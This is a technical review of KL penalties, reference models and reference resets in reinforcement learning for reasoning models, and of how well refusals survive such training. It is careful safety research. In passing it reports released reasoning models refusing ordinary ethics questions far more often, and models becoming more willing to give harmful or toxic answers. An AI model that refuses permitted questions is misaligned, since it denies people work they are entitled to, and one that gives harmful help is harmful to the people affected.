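# Alternatives to a fixed KL anchor for preserving safety during reasoning reinforcement learning

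## What a KL penalty to a reference model does

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics and code. It is the main method behind reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. After this training, a model may refuse fewer harmful requests than it did before, even if it trained only on maths problems. The classic way to limit unwanted change is a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that penalises the model for moving away from the reference, a frozen copy of an earlier model. Many reasoning recipes have weakened or dropped this penalty because it slows learning. Researchers have proposed substitutes that include updating the reference during the run, choosing a safer reference, adding safety rewards, and retraining for safety after the run. A substitute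 has to replace the penalty's effect, which is easiest to see in a single training step.

### One GRPO update

A language model gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and in reinforcement learning this distribution is called the policy. Training samples responses from the policy, scores them, and shifts probability towards the ones that scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method for turning a raw model into an assistant, the score comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people would prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a checking program. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) describes a typical one, which extracts the boxed final answer and compares it with the known solution.

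Many reasoning recipes use some version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used for its reasoning model R1. With the settings in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), one update on maths problems runs like this:

1. The model writes 16 responses to each of 32 questions.
2. The checker gives each response 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (A separate reward covers formatting.)
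3. Within each group of 16, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right response gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.
4. A gradient step makes every token of the responses with positive advantage more likely and every token of the others less likely. A clipping rule limits how much credit a large change can earn, and the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference.

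The group average does the work of a second network. The older algorithm, PPO, had to train a value model of about the policy's own size to estimate how well the policy ought to do on a question. Written out, GRPO gives every token the score

$$\min\{\rho A,\ A\cdot\mathrm{clip}(\rho;\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where A is the advantage of the response and ρ the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The algorithm averages these scores over the tokens of each response, then over the responses in the group, and adjusts the model to raise the result. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

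If all 16 responses are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero. A short lemma in *ExTra* (2026) shows that the reward part of the objective then has no gradient, so if the recipe includes a KL penalty, only the penalty contributes one. *DAPO* (2025), a much-cited open recipe, reports that the number of questions with an all-correct group kept rising during training. It filters such groups out and samples replacements.

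### The optimum: a reweighted reference

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a policy π and a reference on a prompt x, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The sum runs over all responses y, weighted by how often the policy gives them. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it becomes large when the policy often gives responses that the reference almost never gives. Responses that the policy has stopped giving contribute almost nothing.

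The penalised objective is the average reward minus β times this divergence. Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, derives the best possible policy in a few lines. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β, where r is the reward. The reward can then move inside the logarithm, which leaves π divided by π_ref·exp(r/β). A constant Z(x) rescales that denominator so that it sums to 1, and the whole expression becomes a KL divergence between π and a new distribution, plus a term that π cannot affect. A KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions match. The optimum is therefore

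$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words: take the reference, multiply each response's probability by exp(reward/β), and rescale.

Suppose the reference model gives only two responses to a question, a correct one 20% of the time (reward 1) and a wrong one 80% of the time (reward 0). At β = 0.5, the correct response has weight 0.2 × e², about 1.48, against 0.8 for the wrong one, so its share rises to about 65%. The reward minus the penalty is then 0.41. A policy that always gave the correct response would earn a reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.80, for a net of 0.20, which is no better than leaving the model untrained. At β = 0.001, the value used in R1's training, the multiplier is e¹⁰⁰⁰ instead of e², and the correct response's share is practically 100%, because the penalty for always giving it is only 0.0016.

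Even the β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* gives a multiplier of about 72 billion, enough to make a correct response nearly certain when the reference gives it once in a million tries. At the optimum, then, a penalty of the size that reasoning recipes use restrains almost nothing that the reward favours. It does affect the choice between responses with the same reward. At any β above zero, two such responses keep the relative odds they had under the reference, because the same factor multiplies both; at β = 0 the objective no longer distinguishes them. A reference could preserve caution in this way, since an answer checker doesn't score caution. But the objective averages only over the training prompts, so a run on pure maths does not directly penalise a changed answer to a harmful request.

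Real runs also depart from the formula because they stop well before the optimum, and because dividing by the standard deviation changes the penalty's weight relative to the reward from question to question. In the group with 4 right answers, the reward gap between right and wrong answers grows from 1 to about 2.3. With 15 right out of 16, it grows to about 4, so the penalty has less relative weight.

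Another problem is how GRPO estimates the divergence. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so GRPO estimates the KL term from the tokens it has sampled, using an expression known as K3. K3 gives the right value on average, but Shah and colleagues show that its gradient is not the gradient of the divergence, so GRPO does not optimise exactly its stated objective. In their maths runs with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRPO's version trained stably, but versions with the correct gradient produced better models on maths and other subjects. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a correction that multiplies the estimate by the ratio ρ. Without it, tokens that have become much rarer under the policy than under the reference receive very large, unbounded weights, which make the updates noisy.

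### Three models that share the name "reference"

Papers use "reference", "base" and "old policy" loosely, and for safety the differences matter a good deal.

The *pretrained base* has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. The *starting checkpoint* is the model with which the RL run begins, usually after supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. Most people mean this model when they say "the reference". *DeepSeekMath* describes the reference as usually the initial fine-tuned model, and Lambert says it is most often the instruction-tuned one. The *sampling policy* is the model as it stood when it wrote the current batch of responses. In R1's training, each round of sampling produced 8,192 responses, which the developers split into 16 batches for 16 successive updates. By the last batch, the model was 15 updates away from the one that wrote the responses. The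 ratio ρ and the clipping rule concern only this gap, so they limit change within one round but not the total change over a run, which for R1-Zero, the first version of R1, lasted 10,400 steps.

The algorithm listing in *DeepSeekMath* keeps the roles separate with three nested loops. The outer loop sets the reference, the middle one refreshes the sampling policy, and the inner one updates the model. Other papers use the terms more loosely. Shah and colleagues say they use the "initial base model" as the reference in all their experiments, although one of those models is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the GRPO baseline has a KL penalty with the familiar β of 0.04, but it penalises distance from the sampling policy, since the controlled experiments train small models from scratch and have no earlier model to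 preserve. Removing that penalty made GRPO collapse when rewards were sparse, so it helped keep training stable in that setting. But a penalty of this kind doesn't measure how far the model has moved from its behaviour before the run, so it cannot protect anything the model learned earlier.

In zero RL, training starts directly from the base model, without fine-tuning first. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao et al., 2026) did the same with a trillion-parameter model. A frozen copy of the base is a poor safety reference because the base has not been trained to refuse anything. It may continue the text of a question instead of answering it, and its response to a harmful request reflects whatever usually follows such words in its training data. A KL penalty towards the base can therefore preserve fluent language but not refusals. If developers instead started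 from a safety-tuned checkpoint and anchored it to the base, the penalty would pull against the safety training.

### Why reasoning recipes shrink or drop the penalty

In RLHF, the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and the KL penalty keeps the policy producing such text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that a rule-based checker has no such limit, so the penalty can be removed (β = 0), which also saves the memory and computation that the reference model uses. Saving memory can be reason enough to remove it. In *Aryabhata 2* (2026), the policy and reference model together did not fit into the memory of the two available GPUs. *DAPO* argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning long chains of thought moves far from its starting point anyway, but this does not reassure anyone worried about that movement.

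A KL penalty can also slow learning. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) compared versions of a 7-billion-parameter run with and without KL terms, and the run without any had the best average benchmark score and the strongest growth in response length. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a cleaner test, in which the developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0.001, then continued from the resulting checkpoint at both β = 0.001 and β = 0. With the penalty on, the policy moved back towards the original reference until the divergence was close to zero, and the score on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, stalled. The developers set β to 0 for every stage of the released models.

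The formula for the optimum implies that a β of 0.001 should barely restrain the policy, so the Skywork result needs explaining. Two features of GRPO probably contribute: no reward signal opposes the penalty in groups with equal rewards, and the uncorrected K3 estimate can produce very large gradients on tokens that have become rare. Whatever the cause, a small β does not imply that the anchor is weak in practice.

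Developers still differ on whether to use a KL term. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of early replications, lists DAPO, SRPO and MiMo among the recipes without one and Light-R1 and Logic-RL among those that kept it, and both groups had good results. Since then, the larger recipes have tended to drop it. *GLM-5* (2026) uses no KL term in its reasoning stage, "to accelerate RL improvement". *Learning When to Think* (2026), which trains a model to decide how long to reason, sets β to 0 because an anchor would work against behaviours that the starting model rarely shows, such as answering at once. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. He also reports that in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the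 final recipe omitted it.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the penalty but varies its strength by domain, with a weak one or none for mathematics. Tang and colleagues apply the penalty in the first stage of training, anchoring the model to the frozen reference for stability. They then fine-tune the base model on shortened versions of the first-stage model's own solutions, and drop the penalty for the second stage because they say it would restrict exploration.

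These choices rest on evidence about stability and scores. Shah and colleagues say the penalty was meant to reduce language drift, over-optimisation of the reward, and catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of earlier abilities during new training. A rule-based checker makes over-optimisation much less of a concern. Losing refusals is a form of forgetting, though, and the checker does not reduce that risk. A higher AIME score does not show whether a model has lost refusals.

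Reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to stay fairly close to the starting model even without a KL penalty. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which forgetting closely tracked the KL divergence from the initial model (R² = 0.96), and RL drifted less than supervised fine-tuning for the same gain on the new task. But that work measured forgetting as lower performance on earlier tasks, and refusals may be more fragile than skills.

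### How studies measure safety

A KL value measures how far a policy has moved from the reference model. A policy can stay safe after a large move or stop refusing harmful requests after a small one, so safety has to be measured separately.

The basic safety measure is the *unsafe rate*, the share of responses to a set of harmful requests that a judge, often another language model, labels as giving harmful help. If the judge labels 30 of 200 responses this way, the unsafe rate is 15%. For reasoning models, the rate can depend on whether the judge reads the reasoning trace or only the final answer. A model may work out a dangerous procedure in its trace and then decline in its final answer. The answer alone would count as safe, but the trace would count as unsafe because anyone who can see it has the procedure. DeepSeek used the stricter standard when it trained R1, basing the safety reward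 on both the reasoning and the answer but the helpfulness reward on only the final summary.

A model that refuses everything has an unsafe rate of zero but is useless, so a low unsafe rate means little without the *over-refusal* rate, the share of benign requests the model refuses. Tests for over-refusal tend to use benign requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

The *safety tax* is the reasoning ability a reasoning model loses through safety training. If accuracy on a maths benchmark falls from 70% to 63%, the tax is 7 points. Unlike the unsafe rate, it always compares two versions of one model. Unsafe rates and over-refusal rates shift with the judge and the prompts, sometimes by a lot, so a difference between two models in the same study is more informative than a difference between figures from separate papers.

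## How far a fixed reference protects safety

Alternatives to a fixed KL anchor would add little safety if the anchor already kept refusals intact. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case that it does. They combine a proof about the KL-penalised optimum with harmfulness tests on eight fine-tuned models, and conclude that RLVR leaves safety roughly unchanged while supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces damages it. Their measurements support a weaker version of that conclusion, and the proof has little bearing on real runs.

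### The covariance argument

Cho and colleagues treat a response as two random draws. The model first draws a token path, roughly a type of response such as working through the steps or refusing, and then draws tokens that follow it. For a given prompt, each path r has a fixed probability g(r) of earning the reward and a fixed probability s(r) of being safe. The reweighting formula then applies to paths, with the multiplier w(r) = exp(g(r)/β).

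Average safety at the optimum is therefore the reference's average of s·w divided by its average of w. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the change in safety is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,\,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]}$$

The theorem gives this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but the proof establishes an equality. Safety falls if the paths that earn reward tend to be unsafe, and rises if they tend to be safe. If success and safety are statistically independent under the reference, their covariance is zero and the optimum is as safe as the reference for any β. The paper gives the example of a reward that is zero outside the target task.

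When the KL coefficient β is small, a fixed reference can fail to preserve refusals even if the reward is nearly independent of them. Suppose the reference refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time. If neither response earns any reward, the odds stay at nine to one. But suppose a side effect of the reward, such as credit for formatting, gives compliance an average advantage of 0.01. At β = 0.04, the compliant share rises only to 12.5%. At β = 0.001, the same advantage multiplies the odds of compliance by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the optimal policy complies 99.96% of the time.

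For prompts where independence fails, Cho and colleagues prove that safety changes, in the worst case, by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the optimum and the reference. This divergence is the average of (π*/π_ref − 1)² under the reference. The bound is informative only when it is below 1, because a safety rate can't change by more than 100 percentage points.

### Where the guarantee runs out

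In the earlier example of a question that the reference answers correctly 20% of the time, the bound is already 1.12 at β = 0.5. Cho and colleagues apparently trained their 7-billion-parameter models with a β of 0.0001 and their 32-billion-parameter model with a β of 0.001. At such values the optimum is practically always correct, and the bound becomes √(1/p − 1), where p is the reference's success rate. The bound is therefore at least 1 for every question the reference gets right half the time or less, and the model has the most to learn from these questions. Even at a success rate of 90%, the bound allows a change of 33 percentage points.

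A more basic problem is that the theorem covers only prompts in the training set, since its proof finds the best policy for each prompt separately. A run that trains only on maths does not penalise changes in the model's answers to harmful requests, so the conclusion that zero reward leaves behaviour at the reference does not apply to those answers. In practice they do change, because the same weights produce all the model's behaviour. How they change depends on how the network generalises from maths, which the theorem does not model.

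Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, make this gap precise. Let u be the change in the model's weights since the start of the run. For small u, the average KL divergence on the training prompts is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,u^{\top}F\,u$$

where F is the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how strongly each direction of weight change alters the model's responses to those prompts. There is no linear term because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when u is zero. Since F depends on the prompts, a direction that barely alters maths solutions adds almost nothing to the penalty, however much it alters responses to harmful requests. Suppose the curvature in some direction is 0.0001 on maths prompts and 1 on harmful requests. A step of one unit then adds 0.00005 to the divergence that the run penalises and 0.5 to the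 divergence on harmful requests, which the run never computes.

This shows that the penalty gives no guarantee, but it doesn't show that training takes such a step. The reward gradient on maths prompts is a weighted sum of the same log-probability gradients that make up F, so it has no component along a direction with no weight in F. An optimiser such as Adam can still add some movement there, because it rescales the update to each parameter separately. Problems are more likely in directions that matter for both kinds of prompt, such as a general tendency to carry every task through to an answer. The reward favours movement in those directions, and a penalty with a small β does little to oppose it.

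A low per-token KL does not guarantee a small change in the unsafe rate, even on the prompts where the penalty applies. By Pinsker's inequality, if the average divergence over whole responses is at most κ, the unsafe rate on those prompts changes by at most √(κ/2). Latif and colleagues report a GRPO run with β = 0.04 in which the logged divergence stayed below about 0.0019. Using that figure as κ would limit the change to about 3 percentage points. But the log records an average per token, and the responses were roughly 750–800 tokens long, so the divergence over a whole response could be close to 1.5 and the limit about 85 percentage points. The run also used a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests, but the final test used no system prompt. Latif and colleagues therefore say that the logged values do not bound the change in the unsafe rate on the test.

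### Harmfulness before and after training

Cho and colleagues' experiments don't depend on the proof. They compare eight fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with their starting models. Six were trained with RLVR. Three of these are public models, and the researchers trained the other three. The remaining two models, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, were trained by supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning.

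Each model answered 1,418 harmful or sensitive prompts from five sets. The largest set was 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, and the other four covered hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and general harmful questions. The prompts had no system message and ended with an instruction to think step by step. One judge scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 4, and a second, the HarmBench classifier, labelled it harmful or not.

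The pooled harmful rate for the six RLVR models fell by 0.032 (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.041), and their average score fell by only 0.019. For the two supervised models, the harmful rate rose by 0.2475 and the average score rose by 0.828.

Those averages hide an important split. The last column of the table below weights each prompt set by its size, and averaging its six RLVR rows reproduces the pooled figure.

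| Starting model | Training | Harmful rate on BeaverTails prompts | Change over all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | REINFORCE++, maths (trained for the study) | 62.6% → 38.0% | −20.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO, maths (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 62.6% → 52.6% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO, maths (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 26.1% → 28.2% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, code (CodeR1) | 14.3% → 14.9% | +0.6 |
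| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, maths (trained for the study) | 14.3% → 17.1% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO, maths (trained for the study) | 9.9% → 15.7% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% → 27.5% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% → 50.3% | +34.3 |

The whole improvement comes from two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised maths model. Before any RL, this model gave harmful answers to most of the BeaverTails prompts, so there were few refusals for RL to remove. In all four other runs, the model became more harmful, by an average of 2.4 points.

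It is also unclear whether the maths model learned to refuse. In the REINFORCE++ run, the harmful rate on the BeaverTails prompts, as measured by the HarmBench classifier, fell by 25 points, but the other judge's average score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76 out of 4. The classifier doesn't count vague or very short answers as harmful, so the answers may have become less usable without becoming more cautious.

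The largest RLVR model's results deserve more attention than the paper gives them. Its share of harmful answers on the BeaverTails prompts rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, an increase of nearly four standard errors, and its harmfulness score rose from 1.09 to 1.35. Its harmful rate hardly changed on the four smaller prompt sets. Cho and colleagues describe the effect of scale as marginal. That is fair compared with the supervised models, but less so compared with the starting rate, because the share of harmful answers on BeaverTails grew by more than half.

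The safety gap between RLVR and supervised fine-tuning is nonetheless large, and all three 32-billion-parameter models have the same starting point. But the RLVR model learned much less than the supervised models, and a run that teaches a model little has less opportunity to damage it. On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, the RLVR model went from 81.6% to 82.2%, while the supervised models reached 93.2% and 91.6%. On AIME 2024, the RLVR model rose from 13.3% to 16.7%, which is one more problem out of 30, while the supervised models reached 60.0% and 53.3%. The study's own 7-billion-parameter GRPO run lost a point on MATH500.

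The public SimpleRL-Zoo models are better evidence because they did learn a lot. The one trained from Qwen2.5-7B gained almost 14 points on MATH500 and became 2.6 points more harmful. But it started from a pretrained base, so it too had little safety training to lose.

The most relevant baseline for judging the alternatives is the three RLVR runs that started from instruction-tuned models, which showed rises of 0.6, 2.3 and 4.0 points. An alternative that limits the rise to two points therefore does about as well as ordinary RLVR. These figures probably understate the safety loss in a long run that greatly improves reasoning, so a fair test needs its own GRPO baseline, trained on the same data to a similar reasoning score.

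### Runs with and without the penalty

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the KL penalty, because Cho and colleagues have no matching run without one. They attribute the good result to verifiable rewards, but RLVR also trains a model on its own responses, while the two supervised models, OpenThinker and s1.1, imitate reasoning that another model wrote.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) come closest to separating these explanations. They trained four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on one of three target tasks: following instructions, general knowledge, or an arithmetic game. After each run, they measured the accuracy gained on the target task and the average accuracy lost on non-target tasks, which included two safety sets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. For a similar gain, GRPO caused a much smaller loss than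 supervised fine-tuning.

Removing the KL penalty from the GRPO runs, by lowering β from 0.05 to 0, left the trade-off between gain and forgetting about the same, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. A β of 0.05 is at least 50 times the value in Cho and colleagues' runs, and an anchor as weak as theirs would probably make even less difference.

Chen and colleagues instead attribute RL's lower forgetting to training on the model's own samples. They illustrate this with a simulation using bell-shaped distributions, in which the target has an old peak for existing knowledge and a new peak for the task. When the simulated model also has two peaks, the RL objective moves the second peak to the new task and leaves the first largely alone, whereas the supervised objective also takes probability from the first. When the model has only one peak, RL forgets slightly more than supervised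 training. They argue that a real language model is more like the two-peak case.

This is good evidence about forgetting in general but weaker evidence about refusals. The main measure averages the safety sets with the other tasks. When a run targets instruction following, that average covers five tasks, so a 10-point loss on one safety set would raise the average loss by only 2 points, and a gain on another task could hide it. The runs also targeted much narrower tasks than a long reasoning run would.

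Other tests of β in reasoning RL don't report safety. *iGRPO* (2026) tried values from 0 to 0.001, found little difference in overall score, and dropped the penalty to save computation. When *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) removed the penalty from maths training on Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO still raised average accuracy from 41.5% to 54.0%, and the gap between runs with and without the penalty was small. The paper takes this as a sign that the model had not moved far from its base, but accuracy alone cannot show that.

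Two tests report safety, but in runs meant to improve it. *Safety Instincts* (2025) trains models to resist attacks by rewarding responses in which the model is confident. With the KL coefficient β at 0.0001, the model withstood 99.7% of attacks but lost 5.6 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and 3.7 on the coding test HumanEval. A stronger anchor, with β at 0.01, protected reasoning but limited the safety improvement, so the model withstood only 93.6% of attacks.

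*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examines how well safety training survives later fine-tuning. Within the range of β that kept the model helpful, a smaller β during the safety stage let the model move further from the reference and led to a higher safety reward after the later training. Again, the model's safety did not come from staying close to a reference. The safety stage optimizes for a policy whose neighbours also score well, and a tight penalty restricts the search for one too much.

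Given these results, the KL penalty probably doesn't explain most of the safety that RLVR preserves, but the evidence isn't conclusive. None of the studies trains the same safety-tuned model on maths with and without the penalty and reports the unsafe rate separately. That experiment would take few resources, and without it we don't know how much safety is lost by setting β to 0.

### An audit of released reasoning models

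Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion than Cho and colleagues. They compare released reasoning models with instruction-tuned models of similar size, grouping the reasoning models by training method: GRPO-style RL, supervised fine-tuning, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger model's reasoning.

For the GRPO group, average toxicity under a neutral system prompt rose from 17.7% to 31.4%. The rate of stereotyped answers rose from 4.9% to 14.4% under a neutral prompt, and from 1.8% to 11.2% under a jailbreak that named no particular group. Although the models became more permissive in these ways, they also refused ordinary ethics questions more often, with refusals rising from 0.5% to 15.8%.

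The paper's most striking safety figure, a fall from 80% to 20% on the harmful prompts in the HADES set, comes from a test that compared instruction-tuned models only with distilled ones, so it is not a result about RL.

Even the GRPO figures say less about RL than they seem to. DeepScaleR-1.5B, one of the main models in the group, began its RL from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, not from the instruction-tuned model that serves as its baseline. Kini and colleagues tested the distilled model as well, which makes it possible to separate the two steps:

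| Measure | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | R1-distilled model | DeepScaleR, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral prompt | 11.9% | 23.3% | 23.6% |
| Toxicity, prompt forbidding it | 10.5% | 18.0% | 18.5% |
| Stereotyping, neutral prompt | 16.0% | 39.0% | 43.0% |
| Stereotyping, untargeted jailbreak | 6.0% | 25.0% | 22.8% |
| Refusal of ordinary ethics questions | 0.0% | 49.8% | 46.4% |

Almost all of the damage predated RL, which raised stereotyping by four points under the neutral prompt and lowered two other measures by a few points. The paper argues that GRPO-style training must be responsible, because DeepCoder-1.5B, which trained on code, shows about the same toxicity as DeepScaleR. But both models started from the R1-distilled model, which is a simpler explanation. An anchor to that starting checkpoint would at best have preserved the distilled model's faults.

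The KL measurements fit this reading. Kini and colleagues estimated each model's divergence from the instruction-tuned baseline on several kinds of prompt. The distilled model's divergence was 357 on toxicity prompts and 26.6 on ethics questions. For DeepScaleR, the figures were 346 and 19.3, so RL left the model no further from the baseline and perhaps slightly closer. The supervised model s1.1-1.5B was further away, at 474 on toxicity prompts and 410 on ethics questions.

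The same figures illustrate the point about coverage. DeepScaleR's divergence was only 8.5 on questions about recent news, a fortieth of the value on toxicity prompts. Part of that difference must come from length, because the toxicity prompts call for about 150 words and the news questions for an exact answer. Still, divergence measured on one kind of prompt is a poor predictor of divergence on another. The researchers call the KL analysis diagnostic rather than causal.

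### Thinking mode changes safety without any training

The GRPO group in that audit also includes Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, with a separately released instruction-tuned model as its baseline. Any difference between the two models reflects both their different training and the use of thinking mode. Latif and colleagues measured the effect of thinking mode on its own.

Qwen3 models can either answer at once or write out their reasoning first, and a setting in the prompt selects the mode. The weights are the same in both. Latif and colleagues gave four sizes of Qwen3 the same 1,636 harmful requests from two benchmarks, AILuminate and SORRY-Bench, once in each mode, and a Claude model judged the final answers:

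| Model size | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The unsafe rate rose at all four model sizes. The increase was borderline for the 8-billion-parameter model (p = 0.054) and clear for the other three. The increases are larger, from 5 to 13 points, if unsafe reasoning traces also count, but this is partly because a model that doesn't produce a reasoning trace can't have an unsafe one.

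The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. On SORRY-Bench's prompts, scored by the benchmark's own judge, the same 8-billion-parameter model went from fulfilling 37.1% of requests to fulfilling 58.6%.

Both conditions used the same weights, so drift during RL explains none of the difference, and a KL penalty could not have registered it. Qwen's developers trained both modes and could have trained the thinking mode to refuse more, so the result doesn't show that reasoning is inherently unsafe. But a study that compares an instruction-tuned model that answers at once with a reasoning model that thinks first could find a gap of several points even if the RL run did no harm. To measure the run's effect, researchers have to test its starting checkpoint and its final model in the same mode, with the same prompts and judge.

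## Resetting the reference during training

A reference reset keeps the KL penalty but changes the reference model. At some point in the run, the developers copy the current policy into the reference, and the penalty then measures distance from that copy instead of from the starting checkpoint. The measured divergence drops to zero, which gives the policy room to change again. The technique is best known from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), NVIDIA's method for unusually long runs. Resetting helps when the penalty is stalling learning, but it also removes the original model from the objective, so the penalty no longer pulls the policy back toward whatever caution that model had.

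### NVIDIA's recipe

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the problem that ProRL addresses. With a fixed reference, RLVR stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence outweighs the reward in the objective. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) detail NVIDIA's recipe. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, also DeepScaleR's starting point, and trained it on about 136,000 tasks in maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The whole training sequence took about 16,000 GPU-hours.

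Liu and colleagues kept a KL penalty with β = 0.0001. *DAPO* had dropped the penalty because training a model to reason at length moves it far from its starting point anyway. Liu and colleagues reply that this applies mostly to base models, whereas their starting model could already reason coherently. In their tests, a small penalty also slowed entropy collapse, in which a model puts so much probability on one next token that its 16 attempts at a problem come out nearly alike and GRPO has little to compare.

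Even a penalty this small may come to dominate because of the uncorrected K3 estimate, as in the Skywork run. The survey's formula for the update shows how large the effect can be. Besides the part that depends on the advantage, each sampled token gets a weight of

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1\right)$$

where the fraction is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current policy. The weight is zero when the two agree. But suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and training has pushed it down to 0.00005. The ratio is then 10,000 and the weight is about 1, as large as a typical advantage. The policy rarely samples such tokens, but a long run samples a great many tokens, and the further the policy moves, the more of them have extreme ratios. This may also explain the sudden jumps in divergence that Liu and colleagues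 saw.

A reset makes every ratio equal to 1, so the penalty's gradient starts again from zero. NVIDIA's "hard reset" also restarts the optimiser, clearing the running averages of past gradients that it uses to scale each parameter's step. The developers used hard resets in a sequence of eight runs:

| Run | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four kinds of task, with a context limit of about 8,000 tokens | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
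| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Instruction-following tasks added | Responses suddenly grew longer because the model repeated itself and failed to stop |
| 4 and 5 | Penalty for responses that don't end properly | Responses became somewhat shorter, and scores levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | Two hard resets, 32 responses per prompt instead of 16 | Scores and response lengths rose |
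| 8 | Context limit of 16,000 tokens, back to 16 responses | Small gains on hard maths, larger ones elsewhere |

The developers reset the reference when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving. The validation set contained competition maths, programming, graduate-level science, instruction following and one logic puzzle, but no harmful requests. It also overlapped with the final benchmarks, so the reported gains may be slightly overstated.

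Those gains are large for a model of 1.5 billion parameters. In the introduction, they are 14.7 points on maths, 13.9 on coding, 54.8 on logic puzzles, 25.1 on science and 18.1 on instruction following, but three of the five are somewhat higher in the results section. Part of the gain on logic puzzles came from formatting. The starting model put its answers in a box instead of between the required tags, so it failed even easy puzzles.

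The evidence that resets caused the gains is weaker. When Liu and colleagues extended Run 1 without a reset, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply, whereas the run that began with a reset kept improving. But they restarted the optimiser at every reset, so either change could be responsible. They also did not compare the full sequence with an equally long one at β = 0, which would have prevented the penalty from dominating too.

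They didn't measure safety. This starting model would also have been a poor test of safety, because the audit by Kini and colleagues suggests the model had less caution to lose than an instruction-tuned one.

### DeepSeek's fixed schedule

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek also reset its reference, replacing it with the latest policy every 400 steps for R1-Zero and in the first RL stage of R1. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so its reference was reset 25 times before the end of the run. DeepSeek's stated reason resembles NVIDIA's: a policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and updating the reference balances exploration against stability. The outer loop of the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* already updated the reference this way. The best-known reasoning recipe therefore had a KL term throughout but never a strictly fixed anchor.

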